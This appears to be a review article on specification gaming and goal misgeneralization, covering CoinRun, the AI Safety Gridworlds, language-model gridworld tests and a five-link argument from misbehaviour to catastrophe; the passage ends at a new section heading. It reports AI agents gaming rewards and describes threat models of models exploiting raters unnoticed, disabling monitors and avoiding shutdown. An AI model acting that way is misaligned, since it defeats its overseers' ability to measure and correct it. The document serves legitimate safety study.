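# Evidence for specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, from toy environments to coding agents

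## What do specification gaming and goal misgeneralization predict that an experiment can check?

Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization are two ways a machine-learning system can end up doing something its designers did not want. In specification gaming, the system scores well on the stated measure by means its designers did not intend. In goal misgeneralization, the measure was correct, but in a new situation the system uses its skills to pursue a different goal, one that happened to earn the same reward during training. AI safety researchers study both because of an older, broader worry that a very capable system with the wrong goal could do catastrophic and permanent harm. Nobody can test that worry directly, but the two ideas turn part of it into claims that an experiment can disprove, about what training rewards and how learned behaviour carries over to new situations.

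### Why a reward is a proxy

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. The result is a policy (a rule for choosing actions) tuned to collect as much reward over time as possible. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gets positive reward for putting a mug in the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The owner wants a clean house with everything in its place, but the training procedure uses only the reward. If the reward penalizes only visible clutter, a robot that shoves things under the table gets as much reward as one that tidies.

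The reward is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in that agrees with the intended objective in some situations and not in others. Designers often have little choice but to use one, because some aims, such as an appropriately polite tone, are too hard to write down, and others are easy to detect but too rare to learn from. To win NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. An agent learning from scratch almost never gets that far, so researchers commonly train on the game's score instead. Dharna and colleagues recount that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents learned to stay on the early levels and keep killing monsters without making progress toward the amulet.

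Designers also add small rewards for intermediate progress, a practice known as reward shaping, and for this there is a safe form. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999, as *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) recalls, that a bonus of the form

F(s, a, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

leaves the best policy unchanged. Here s and s′ are the states before and after action a, φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The reason is easiest to see with γ = 1. The bonuses along a path then add up to the difference in φ between its end and its start, so an agent that travels in a circle gains nothing.

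Many rewards lack this form. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to maximize its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

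Language models raise the same problem. Their developers first train them to predict text and then commonly use reinforcement learning to improve their answers. The grader, which scores each output, may be a person, another model, a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) or a reward model, which developers train on comparisons of outputs to predict which output people prefer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a proxy reward as misspecified whenever it ranks outputs differently from the true objective. By that standard, few graders are free of error. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) points out that user ratings stand in for helpful conversation and passing tests for working code. Neither covers everything that people care about. The practical question is whether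 training leads the model to produce outputs that the grader ranks wrongly, and how much quality suffers when it does.

### From an idealized agent to a training process

Older arguments for catastrophic risk started with an agent that already had a goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, express their goals as a utility function (a single scale for ranking outcomes) and guard that function against changes. They would also tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers took explicit steps to prevent it. This leaves open where a wrong goal would come from, and whether a neural network has a goal in the sense his argument requires.

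Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) made much the same complaint in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They observed that most earlier writing relied on abstract concepts from classical AI, which raised the question of whether any version of the argument applied to modern deep learning. They think one does, and they rebuilt it around how developers now train models. Developers first train a large network on a lot of data, then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

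Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization both involve training in this way, but the error occurs in different places. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference with three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers want, the design objective is the reward or other score they actually train on, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. Specification gaming occurs when the design objective differs from the ideal objective, and goal misgeneralization occurs when the revealed objective differs from the design objective.

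**Specification gaming.** A teacher who wants pupils to learn the material gives credit for correct homework, and a pupil copies the answers from a friend. This example comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind post that did much to establish the term. In one of the post's machine examples, a robot was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the robot flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

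Krakovna began a public list of such cases in April 2018 with 30 entries, and by 2020 it held around 60. The paper by Dharna and colleagues is a sequel to a different collection, in which Lehman and colleagues gathered similar stories from evolutionary computation and artificial life in 2020. The sequel contains 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new accounts from the scientists themselves, and mostly leaves out staged demonstrations. These collections established that the behaviour occurs across many kinds of system, but they don't show how often, because people report the striking cases and nobody counted the training runs in which nothing odd happened.

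The lists also showed that specification gaming is hard to define. In the original post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Krakovna conceded that the category was "somewhat vague" and aimed to cover clear hacks rather than merely poor solutions. Krakovna and colleagues later placed the flipped block at one end of a spectrum and Move 37 at the other. The Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 in 2016, and the move startled experts and helped win the game. Both were unexpected ways to satisfy the stated goal. They differ in whether the designers are glad of the result, and Krakovna and colleagues say they have no objective way to tell the two types apart.

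In a more recent paper on language models, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as gaming if it scores highly on an evaluation function and the model's developers or users did not intend it. They also note that some writers use "reward hacking" only for exploits during reinforcement learning, while others include exploits after training. Here the term has the broad sense of specification gaming against a grader, in training or in use.

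Shah and colleagues illustrate goal misgeneralization with a hypothetical AI system that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice usually met her friends in restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "arrange what Alice prefers" led to the same bookings and the same approval. When the pandemic comes, Alice wants video calls instead. A system that had learned the first goal would still competently reserve tables, and might even try to persuade her to meet in a restaurant. The feedback it received in training was correct, but didn't show which of the two goals it was meant to learn.

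Training selects a function by its score on the training data. Misgeneralization becomes possible when two functions score well on that data but differ on data the system receives later. Training produces one or the other depending on the model's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution it tends to find first, and partly on chance.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) give two conditions that are necessary for goal misgeneralization but do not guarantee it. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, since otherwise the agent may just memorize a sequence of moves. Some proxy must also correlate with the intended objective in training but not out of distribution, that is, in situations that differ systematically from those seen in training. In their best-known example, an agent that always found a coin at the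 right-hand end of a level learned to run to the right. Langosco and colleagues expect the failure when the proxy is easier to learn than the intended objective, either because it depends on simpler features or because it provides feedback more often.

Researchers in this literature use "goal" in a limited sense. Langosco and colleagues refer to a behavioural objective, meaning the objective that an agent's behaviour appears to optimize. Shah and colleagues' definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or want to pursue it.

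### Opposite signatures

Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization predict different patterns of scores, which an experiment can check. Langosco and colleagues write that a system that exploits a misspecified reward scores highly on that reward, while one that has misgeneralized scores poorly on the reward it was trained with.

| | Specification gaming | Goal misgeneralization | Capability failure |
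|---|---|---|---|
| Intended outcome | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Score on the training reward when the failure appears | High | Low | Low |
| Skill when the failure appears | Present | Present | Missing |
| Fault in the training reward | Yes | No | Not needed |
| New situation | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |

To apply the table, one has to know the training reward, and outsiders rarely know it for commercial models. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned on human preferences, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store, although its developers wanted it to be harmless as well as helpful. Shah and colleagues suggested this as a possible case of goal misgeneralization, since the model may have seen mostly innocent questions in training and learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told its raters during training to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness.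 If the raters would have preferred the shoplifting advice, the feedback was at fault and the case belongs in the specification gaming column. One of the model's developers guessed that raters had disagreed with each other, and Shah and colleagues did not settle the question.

### What a valid test needs

Researchers have to define the intended objective before they watch the agent. Otherwise they could label any surprising behavior a failure or a clever solution after the fact. The test also needs a proxy that can diverge from that objective, because as long as the two agree, researchers can't tell which one the agent is pursuing. Finally, it needs a measure of success that does not rely on the proxy.

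Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built these requirements into a set of small grid worlds, each at most 10 by 10 cells. Every world has a reward function R, which the agent receives, and a performance function R*, which it never sees. In one world, the agent gets +50 for reaching a goal and −1 for every time step, and a box blocks its way. If the agent takes the shorter route, it pushes the box into a position it cannot move it back from. R does not depend on where the box ends up, but R* deducts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. Leike and colleagues call a world a specification problem if R and R* differ, and a robustness problem if they are identical. Robustness problems test whether the agent still performs well when its surroundings change, among other disturbances.

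Leike and colleagues judge an agent by a standard it cannot observe. They accept that this may seem unfair, but reply that real designers will probably also have aims that their reward does not express. The 2026 *Cleaning Gridworld* study takes a similar approach. Its design sets the gap between the proxy and the true objective in advance, so researchers can measure exactly how a remedy changes that gap.

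Even a hidden measure can be misleading, because an agent can score well on it by mistake. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the gridworlds to text and gave them to language models. One world contains a tile that may shut the agent down, and the hidden score rewards an agent for not interfering with the shutdown. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden measure, about the maximum, and −1.64 on the visible one. It looked safe by the hidden measure, but its written reasoning showed that it had walked into the tile after mistaking it for an object to collect.

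Çağatan and Zhao also withheld the purpose of each task, so a bad result might have meant only that the model did not know what to do. To check this, they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in a gridworld version of the boat race. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without the instruction. They conclude that ambiguity was not the main problem. This seems too strong, since one sentence of instruction closed more than half the gap between the two models. Without that instruction, Qwen3-235B-Instruct's visible score was also only −19.94, out of a maximum near 50, whereas an agent gaming the visible reward should score well on it. The result in another of their worlds looks more like specification gaming. GPT-5-mini took a shortcut through a hazardous area whether or not a supervisor was present, and averaged 28.09 on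 the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden one.

Any test of goal misgeneralization has to rule out capability failure as an explanation. An agent that stops acting competently in a new setting also scores low, so a low score alone is not evidence about its goal. When Shah and colleagues turned one agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. So besides a low score, they require that the agent visibly keep its skills and come close to the best possible score on some other non-trivial task. It must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do the task. This last requirement is the hardest to check, and Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional.

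Langosco and colleagues offer a stricter version, which compares two probabilities for the path τ that an agent follows in the test environment. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of that path if the agent was pursuing some goal. The second, p_dev(τ), is its probability if the agent was mechanically following a fixed rule. Goal misgeneralization means that reward is low while p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). In a small maze, the calculation gave a probability above 0.999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, and about 0.07 for an agent that had memorized one route and then got lost. But the method needs a prior probability for every goal the agent might have, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. Most experiments use simpler controls, such as calculating how often an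 agent that ignored the target would hit it by accident.

The distinction affects the choice of remedy as well as the diagnosis. Suppose an agent plans by predicting the consequences of its actions and then rating those consequences. Better predictions should reduce capability failures, but Ngo and colleagues point out that they could make the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal if its ratings are biased.

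In tests of specification gaming, incompetence distorts the result in the opposite direction, because a model too weak to find an exploit looks honest. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues saw some of this in their more complicated tasks, where certain models made too little progress to have a chance to cheat. For this reason, they had designed several exploits to require little skill, though this design may miss the more elaborate cheating that the strongest models are capable of.

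### Five links from misbehaviour to catastrophe

A system can pass all of these checks, and so count as a real case of gaming or misgeneralization, without being dangerous. The argument from such cases to catastrophe depends on several further claims. This report uses its own arrangement of the argument into five links, given below.

1. Training yields unintended behaviour in capable systems. Toy agents can show the mechanism, but the claim concerns systems that can do difficult and useful work.
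2. The behaviour reflects a goal that holds across situations. The alternative is a habit tied to one type of task or one type of grader, which would disappear when the setting changed.
3. The behaviour survives correction or escapes detection. Developers retrain models, repair faulty tests and monitor what their systems do, so a fault that they can see and remove does not get past this point.
4. The system acts on the goal when stakes are high, including against oversight. Cheating on a programming exercise does not establish this. Disabling a monitor in order to keep cheating would come closer.
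5. The harm cannot be undone. A deleted database with a backup is an accident, and an expensive one perhaps, but people recover from it.

All five links must hold, so strong evidence for one cannot make up for weak evidence for another. Ngo and colleagues make a similar argument in a different order. In their account, models learn to exploit human raters' errors selectively, where they predict that nobody will notice. The models also acquire goals that reach beyond their training tasks, and pursue them by gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, until people permanently lose control. Ngo and colleagues introduce concealment early, as part of reward hacking, whereas the list above gives it its own link because an experimenter can vary monitoring and retraining separately. The drives Omohundro described belong to the fourth link, and he assumes the second, that the system has a stable goal.

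## What did CoinRun and other small environments show about learned goals?

To produce goal misgeneralization on purpose, Langosco and colleagues built environments where the intended objective and a proxy coincide in training but not at test. They adapted games from Procgen, an arcade-style suite that generates levels automatically so that an agent has to learn skills that carry over to levels it has never seen.

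### The coin at the end of the level

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which also ends the level. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. After training, they moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still made its way competently to the end of the level, but it generally ran past the coin.

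The reward was correct, but touching the coin and going to the right earned the same points in every training level. More training on those levels would therefore not have penalized an agent for learning to go to the right instead of learning to touch the coin.

The failure was also easy to reduce. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go to the coin at test time, and more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another training algorithm and let the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training. The resulting agent could find the coin anywhere in the level.

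This counts against the third link of the risk argument, that misbehaviour survives correction or escapes detection. A developer who saw the agent run past the coin could easily fix the problem. But the developer has to know to vary the coin's position, and nobody can vary every feature of the world in advance. Shah and colleagues point out that training always leaves a great many features fixed, such as the absence of a major world war and the price of clean water.

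### How far the agent ignores the coin

Langosco and colleagues compared the agent with a policy that could not see the coin and so collected it only by accident. Even the agent trained only with the coin in a fixed place missed it less often than this policy would. The agent seems to have been weakly attracted to the coin, but not enough to turn around for it.

Two other groups found less evidence that trained agents pursue the coin. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible to their trained agent and found that its reward hardly changed. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude policy that switched randomly among three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the gap of 3.63 percentage points may come entirely from the trained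 agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

Making the coin invisible is the best of these controls because it removes only the sight of the coin, whereas comparing a trained agent with a crude policy also changes the agent's skill. But the groups trained different agents and used different baselines, so one agent may have been slightly attracted to the coin and another not at all. It is safe to say that the coin had little influence on where these agents went. In one level described by Armstrong and colleagues, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

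Armstrong and colleagues also tried to repair the agent without giving it any reward in the new levels. They used ACE, a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong works. Their agent explored 50 test levels and recorded images, which the algorithm compared with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person looked at a typical image for each and chose the coin. After 100,000 more steps of training on the chosen function, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. Another version, which involved no human choice, maximized the average of the two candidates and collected the coin in 65.42% of levels, improving on the standard agent by half as much.

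The agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, so they overstate the result when they present it as a solution to the CoinRun problem. The agent had also practised in the test levels, unlike the standard agent, so practice may explain some of its gain. But the result suggests that the agent's experience contained enough information to list the plausible goals, and that a single answer from a person could then help to choose between them.

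### Which proxy an agent picks up

Langosco and colleagues also tested a different kind of proxy, location, in a maze where a mouse had to reach a piece of cheese that always lay in the upper right corner during training. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around that corner, and gradually enlarged the region. The agents found the cheese more often as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This result is more troubling than the one in CoinRun because the agents relied on the corner even though it no longer perfectly predicted reward during training.

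A second maze rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, which was placed at random so that the agent could not rely on a fixed location. At test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could match the colour or the shape but not both. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the only path to the gem). The training reward was equally compatible with either goal, so whether this is an error depends on what the designers intended. Langosco and colleagues therefore call it goal misgeneralization only if the agent was supposed to collect lines. The experiment is better read as a measurement of this kind of network's inductive bias.

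In both mazes, the proxy predicted the reward perfectly or almost perfectly, at least at first. A game called Keys and Chests removed that condition. The agent moves through a maze collecting keys, each of which opens one chest, and earns reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key it could find did well. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

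The agent kept pursuing keys when they were no longer a means of getting reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it may have learned this because keys offer more frequent feedback than chests do. The example matters for the wider argument because the basic drives that Omohundro described, such as acquiring resources, are also means to other ends. But the agent in the maze gained nothing from its surplus keys. It was following a habit that used to earn reward, rather than working out that keys would be useful.

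### Two proxies in one agent

The CoinRun agent might have learned to go to the right, or to go to the tall wall at the end. To separate these explanations, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept going right.

The training method, proximal policy optimization, uses an actor to choose moves and a critic to estimate how much reward will follow from the current position. During training, the critic's estimates help determine which of the actor's moves to reinforce. Langosco and colleagues fed the critic 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the agent approached the permeable wall, the critic gave its highest value to the position just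 before the wall. An actor that followed these estimates would have stopped there or come back after passing through.

So the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, even though the two shared most of their visual processing. Langosco and colleagues conclude that misgeneralization could occur even if the critic had learned the true value of every position, since the actor might still learn something else. The finding also complicates the second link of the risk argument, which requires the behaviour to reflect a goal that holds across situations. Someone who inspected this agent's value estimates to find its goal would have predicted the wrong behaviour at the wall.

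### Agents and devices

For all of these cases, Langosco and colleagues inferred the goal by watching the agent and choosing a plausible description. Their formal definition, which compares how probable a path τ is for a goal-directed agent and for a fixed rule (a "device"), was meant to make this less subjective. They took the distinction from earlier work by Orseau and colleagues, and write the two probabilities as sums:

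p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first sum runs over every reward function R that the agent might be pursuing, and the second runs over every device d. In both sums, η is the prior probability of that reward function or device. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal R.

Langosco and colleagues tried this in a 20-by-20 grid. Each possible reward function gave a reward of 1 for standing on one particular accessible cell, and all had equal prior probability. A device chose its move based only on the type of cell directly ahead of it (empty, wall, start or goal). Both hypotheses allowed for some random moves. The table gives the negative logarithms of the two probabilities, so a lower number means that the hypothesis explains the path better.

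| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Knows one route and wanders when it starts elsewhere | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation sorts all four correctly, but Langosco and colleagues generated these paths with a script rather than a trained network. The script took the shortest route to a cell in the goal-directed cases and random steps for the wanderer. The test therefore shows that the formula can sort paths whose origin is known, but nobody applied it to the CoinRun agent.

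The formula would be difficult to apply in a large environment. The gridworld has at most a few hundred possible goals, and the probability of a path given a goal, p(τ | R), is easy to calculate. Neither is true of a large environment. One way to compute p(τ | R) there would be to train a new agent on each goal and observe its behaviour, which Langosco and colleagues describe as intractable. The result also depends on which devices, or fixed rules, are considered. "Keep moving right" is simple enough to be a device, and if the list includes it, the formula might no longer favour a goal. Still, the CoinRun agent seems to be more than a fixed rule because it steers around hazards in levels it has never seen.

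### Wrong goals without reinforcement learning

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition of goal misgeneralization that did not need a reward function, and they looked for examples that fit it. In one, they gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt describing a computer system that evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3 and asks the user for any unknown values. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user had told it what 6 was.

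According to the prompt, the system gives its answer once it knows all the values, which covered this case. But all ten examples fitted the intended rule and "ask at least one question and then answer" equally well. Shah and colleagues call the second rule the misgeneralized goal. One could equally say that the model copied the format of a short list of examples, and their definition does not distinguish the two explanations because it requires only that behaviour be consistent with a goal. The experiment also involved no training on the task. It extends the idea to a large language model but is weak evidence about what such a model learns from training.

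Another example involves no neural network. Alice wants an assistant to learn her taste in flights from two past bookings. She likes to save money, strongly prefers non-stop flights and dislikes flying at night, so her true weights for cost, stops and night flights are (−1, −5, −3). Both times she booked a non-stop flight at night, and every alternative had a stop. A large enough penalty on stops is sufficient to explain both choices, so the other two weights can take almost any modest value. The assistant searches for weights that predict her choices and happens to settle on (1, −5, 2), which fit both bookings perfectly. On a new list of flights, it chooses an expensive one at night, the worst on offer by her own preferences.

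In other cases, the agent's own success created the new situation. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a gridworld with monsters, where it could pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields it no longer needed, and collected fewer apples as a result. Training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem.

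A second gridworld had no separate test phase. The agent earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was still clumsy, chopping faster was always better. Once it became competent, it cleared the forest and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and never came back. This is the only one of these experiments with an outcome that more learning could not repair, which is the subject of the fifth link. However, the designers made that outcome possible by choosing the regrowth rate.

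Most of these environments were built to produce the failure, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such examples are little evidence of how often it happens. They describe one clear case that nobody designed for the purpose. Other researchers had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, alongside a bot that knew the order, and the agent learned to follow the bot. When Shah and colleagues replaced the bot with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that too, collecting one penalty after another and scoring far below an agent that moved at random. Its observations included its own reward, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem. Besides the reward, the training had included an objective of predicting where the bot was, which may have made following easier to learn than the reward alone would have.

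### When revealing situations are rare

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels was enough to reduce goal misgeneralization. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when such levels are rarer, and whether training can seek them out. They separate levels where pursuing the proxy is also the best way to pursue the true goal from "distinguishing" levels, where a policy that is ideal for the proxy can lose more than some amount C of true return. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels.

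Ordinary training aims to maximize average return and stops within some ε of the best possible average. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, the policy counts as a success in training. In deployment, such a policy can be ideal for the proxy yet fall more than βC short of the best return on the true goal. The theorem guarantees that the acceptable policies include one like this, but whether training finds it depends on inductive bias.

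The alternative is to minimize regret, the gap between the return a policy gets in a level and the best return any policy could get there:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here V is expected return, π is the policy and θ is the level. In the minimax version of this objective, an adversary picks the levels where the policy's regret is greatest, and the policy is trained to minimize its regret on them. A policy that can see which level it is in could in principle be optimal in all of them, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in every level, so whatever mixture of levels it meets in deployment, goal misgeneralization can't lower its expected return by more than ε below the optimum.

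Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three gridworlds modelled on the earlier experiments. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents pursued the proxy until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal, both in a maze with cheese in the corner and in a version of Keys and Chests. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough to stop agents from pursuing the proxy. A developer therefore could not rely on the 2% figure from CoinRun in other environments.

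Training methods that approximate the regret-seeking adversary did better. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, all of them produced agents that found the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method produced agents that pursued the true goal in every environment at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. But it used the exact best return for each level, computed by a graph algorithm. Without this, the method had to estimate the best return from the highest the agent had ever achieved, and in Keys and Chests that estimate was so misleading that the method did worse than ordinary training. In levels with few chests, an agent rarely achieves the best result, so the adversary underestimates how much better the agent could have done.

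Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that the guarantee also assumes developers can train in the distinguishing situations and that the reward there is correct. For some aims, the second assumption cannot hold. If developers want a system to report truthfully on something they cannot observe, they have no way to reward the right answer in the cases where it matters. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can then guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Training may instead produce a system that predicts what its evaluator would accept.

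### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers train modern language models in several stages, and the experiments so far used only one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens when an agent learns one goal and then another. Their agents moved through mazes of 8 by 8 cells towards an object with a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned a single goal, and another 96 started as copies of those and trained on a second goal.

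Each agent then faced 276 test environments, one for every pair of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that it had never seen in training. Brown and Young recorded which object the agent reached first in 100 attempts per pair. Nothing in training had required the agents to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, and they could have behaved erratically. To find out, Brown and Young assigned each object a score for each agent, and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

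P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A)))

They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. The scores could not have predicted the agent's choices this well if its preferences had been circular, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

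These preferences depended more on shape than on colour, in line with earlier findings about the convolutional networks that process the images. But the agent in the second maze of Langosco and colleagues also had a convolutional network, and it followed colour. The general type of network was evidently not enough to predict which feature an agent would follow.

After the second stage of training, the agents still valued features of their first goal, even where the second goal did not share them. When the two goals did have a feature in common, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about whatever was new in the second goal. Brown and Young account for this with a small model, which represents an agent's preferences by a vector w of only ten numbers. The value of an object is v = φ · Sw, where φ lists the object's features and S is a matrix describing how strongly each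 feature registers and which ones the agent confuses. Training on a goal g changes the vector approximately as follows:

w_new = w + [(1/τ − v_g) / ‖Sᵀφ_g‖²] Sᵀφ_g

Training on a goal stops having an effect when v_g reaches 1/τ. Each update moves w only in the direction of the current goal's features, so preferences in other directions don't change. If the agent already values a feature that the new goal shares, v_g starts close to 1/τ and the update is small, so the agent learns little about the other features. When Brown and Young fitted the model to single-stage agents alone, it also predicted the preferences of two-stage agents. A variant that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order seems to account for a small part of the differences between agents.

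This is better evidence for the second link than CoinRun provides. The preferences were consistent across hundreds of pairings and persisted after the training goal changed. But they came from one network design in one type of maze, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once, relying on the large number of combinations to average out chance.

Developers correct models by retraining them, but the persistence in these runs is weak evidence for the third link because the second stage of training did nothing to discourage the old preference. That stage contained only the new goal object, so an agent that still preferred red crosses never encountered one and never lost reward by going to one. Retraining aimed at a known fault would be a harder test.

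### The spurious-correlation objection

Machine-learning researchers have long known that networks rely on features that happen to predict the right answer in the training data. A sceptic could say that goal misgeneralization is just a more alarming name for this. Shah and colleagues come close to that view when they suggest that image classifiers that relied on the wrong cue can be seen as examples of goal misgeneralization too. One classifier was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, and another told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Shah and colleagues suggest "detect rulers" and "detect snow" as the goals.

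Langosco and colleagues accept that the problems are related. But they argue that a model whose skills break down in a new situation can at worst cause an accident, while one that keeps its skills and applies them to the wrong goal can steer itself into arbitrarily bad states. They add that reinforcement learning lets us separate skills, which roughly correspond to knowing how the environment works, from goals, which correspond to the reward. This is hard to do for a classifier, whose only action is to name a category. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a similar distinction, describing what their agents learn as a shortcut reward function.

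The misleading bot fits the reply that competence makes a wrong goal more harmful, since the agent that competently followed the bot did far worse than one that moved at random. CoinRun fits less well. An agent that ran past the coin lost only the points for the coin, and it collected at least as many coins as a policy that could not see them. The effect of competence therefore depends on whether the environment contains something harmful for the agent to do.

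The consistent preferences that Brown and Young found do not settle the matter either. Brown and Young model those preferences as weights on colours and shapes, which would also describe a network that relies on correlated features. The sceptic is therefore largely right about the cause. The mechanism is the same, and so is the usual remedy of more varied training data. Describing a system as having a goal is useful because it lets researchers predict something that describing correlations does not, which is that the system will overcome obstacles on the way to the wrong target. It also suggests a test, in which researchers offer the system two targets that training never separated and see which one it heads for. Later experiments on reward-seeking in language models follow the same logic. Calling a snow detector's output a goal adds no such prediction, because the detector has no obstacles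 to overcome.

The older arguments about risk require something stronger than this. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training might produce a model that runs its own optimization process, searching through possible actions for those that best serve an internal objective. They called this mesa-optimization. Such a system might find new ways to serve the wrong objective, including ways of avoiding correction, and the fourth link depends on some such ability. Langosco and colleagues state that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimization, and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. An agent that runs right in CoinRun might be planning a route to the end of the level, or it might have learned many reactions to pits, enemies and walls that together carry it there. Either way, it behaves the same in these levels, and none of the games included an overseer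 to evade.

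## What happens to true quality when a reward model is optimized too hard?

The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. When a language model is trained on human preferences, the reward is usually wrong in places, because the reward model sometimes incorrectly predicts what people prefer. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If that applies here, training a model to score ever higher should eventually make its answers worse. Researchers call that stage overoptimization, and they have measured when it starts and how steeply quality declines.

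### A model in place of the raters

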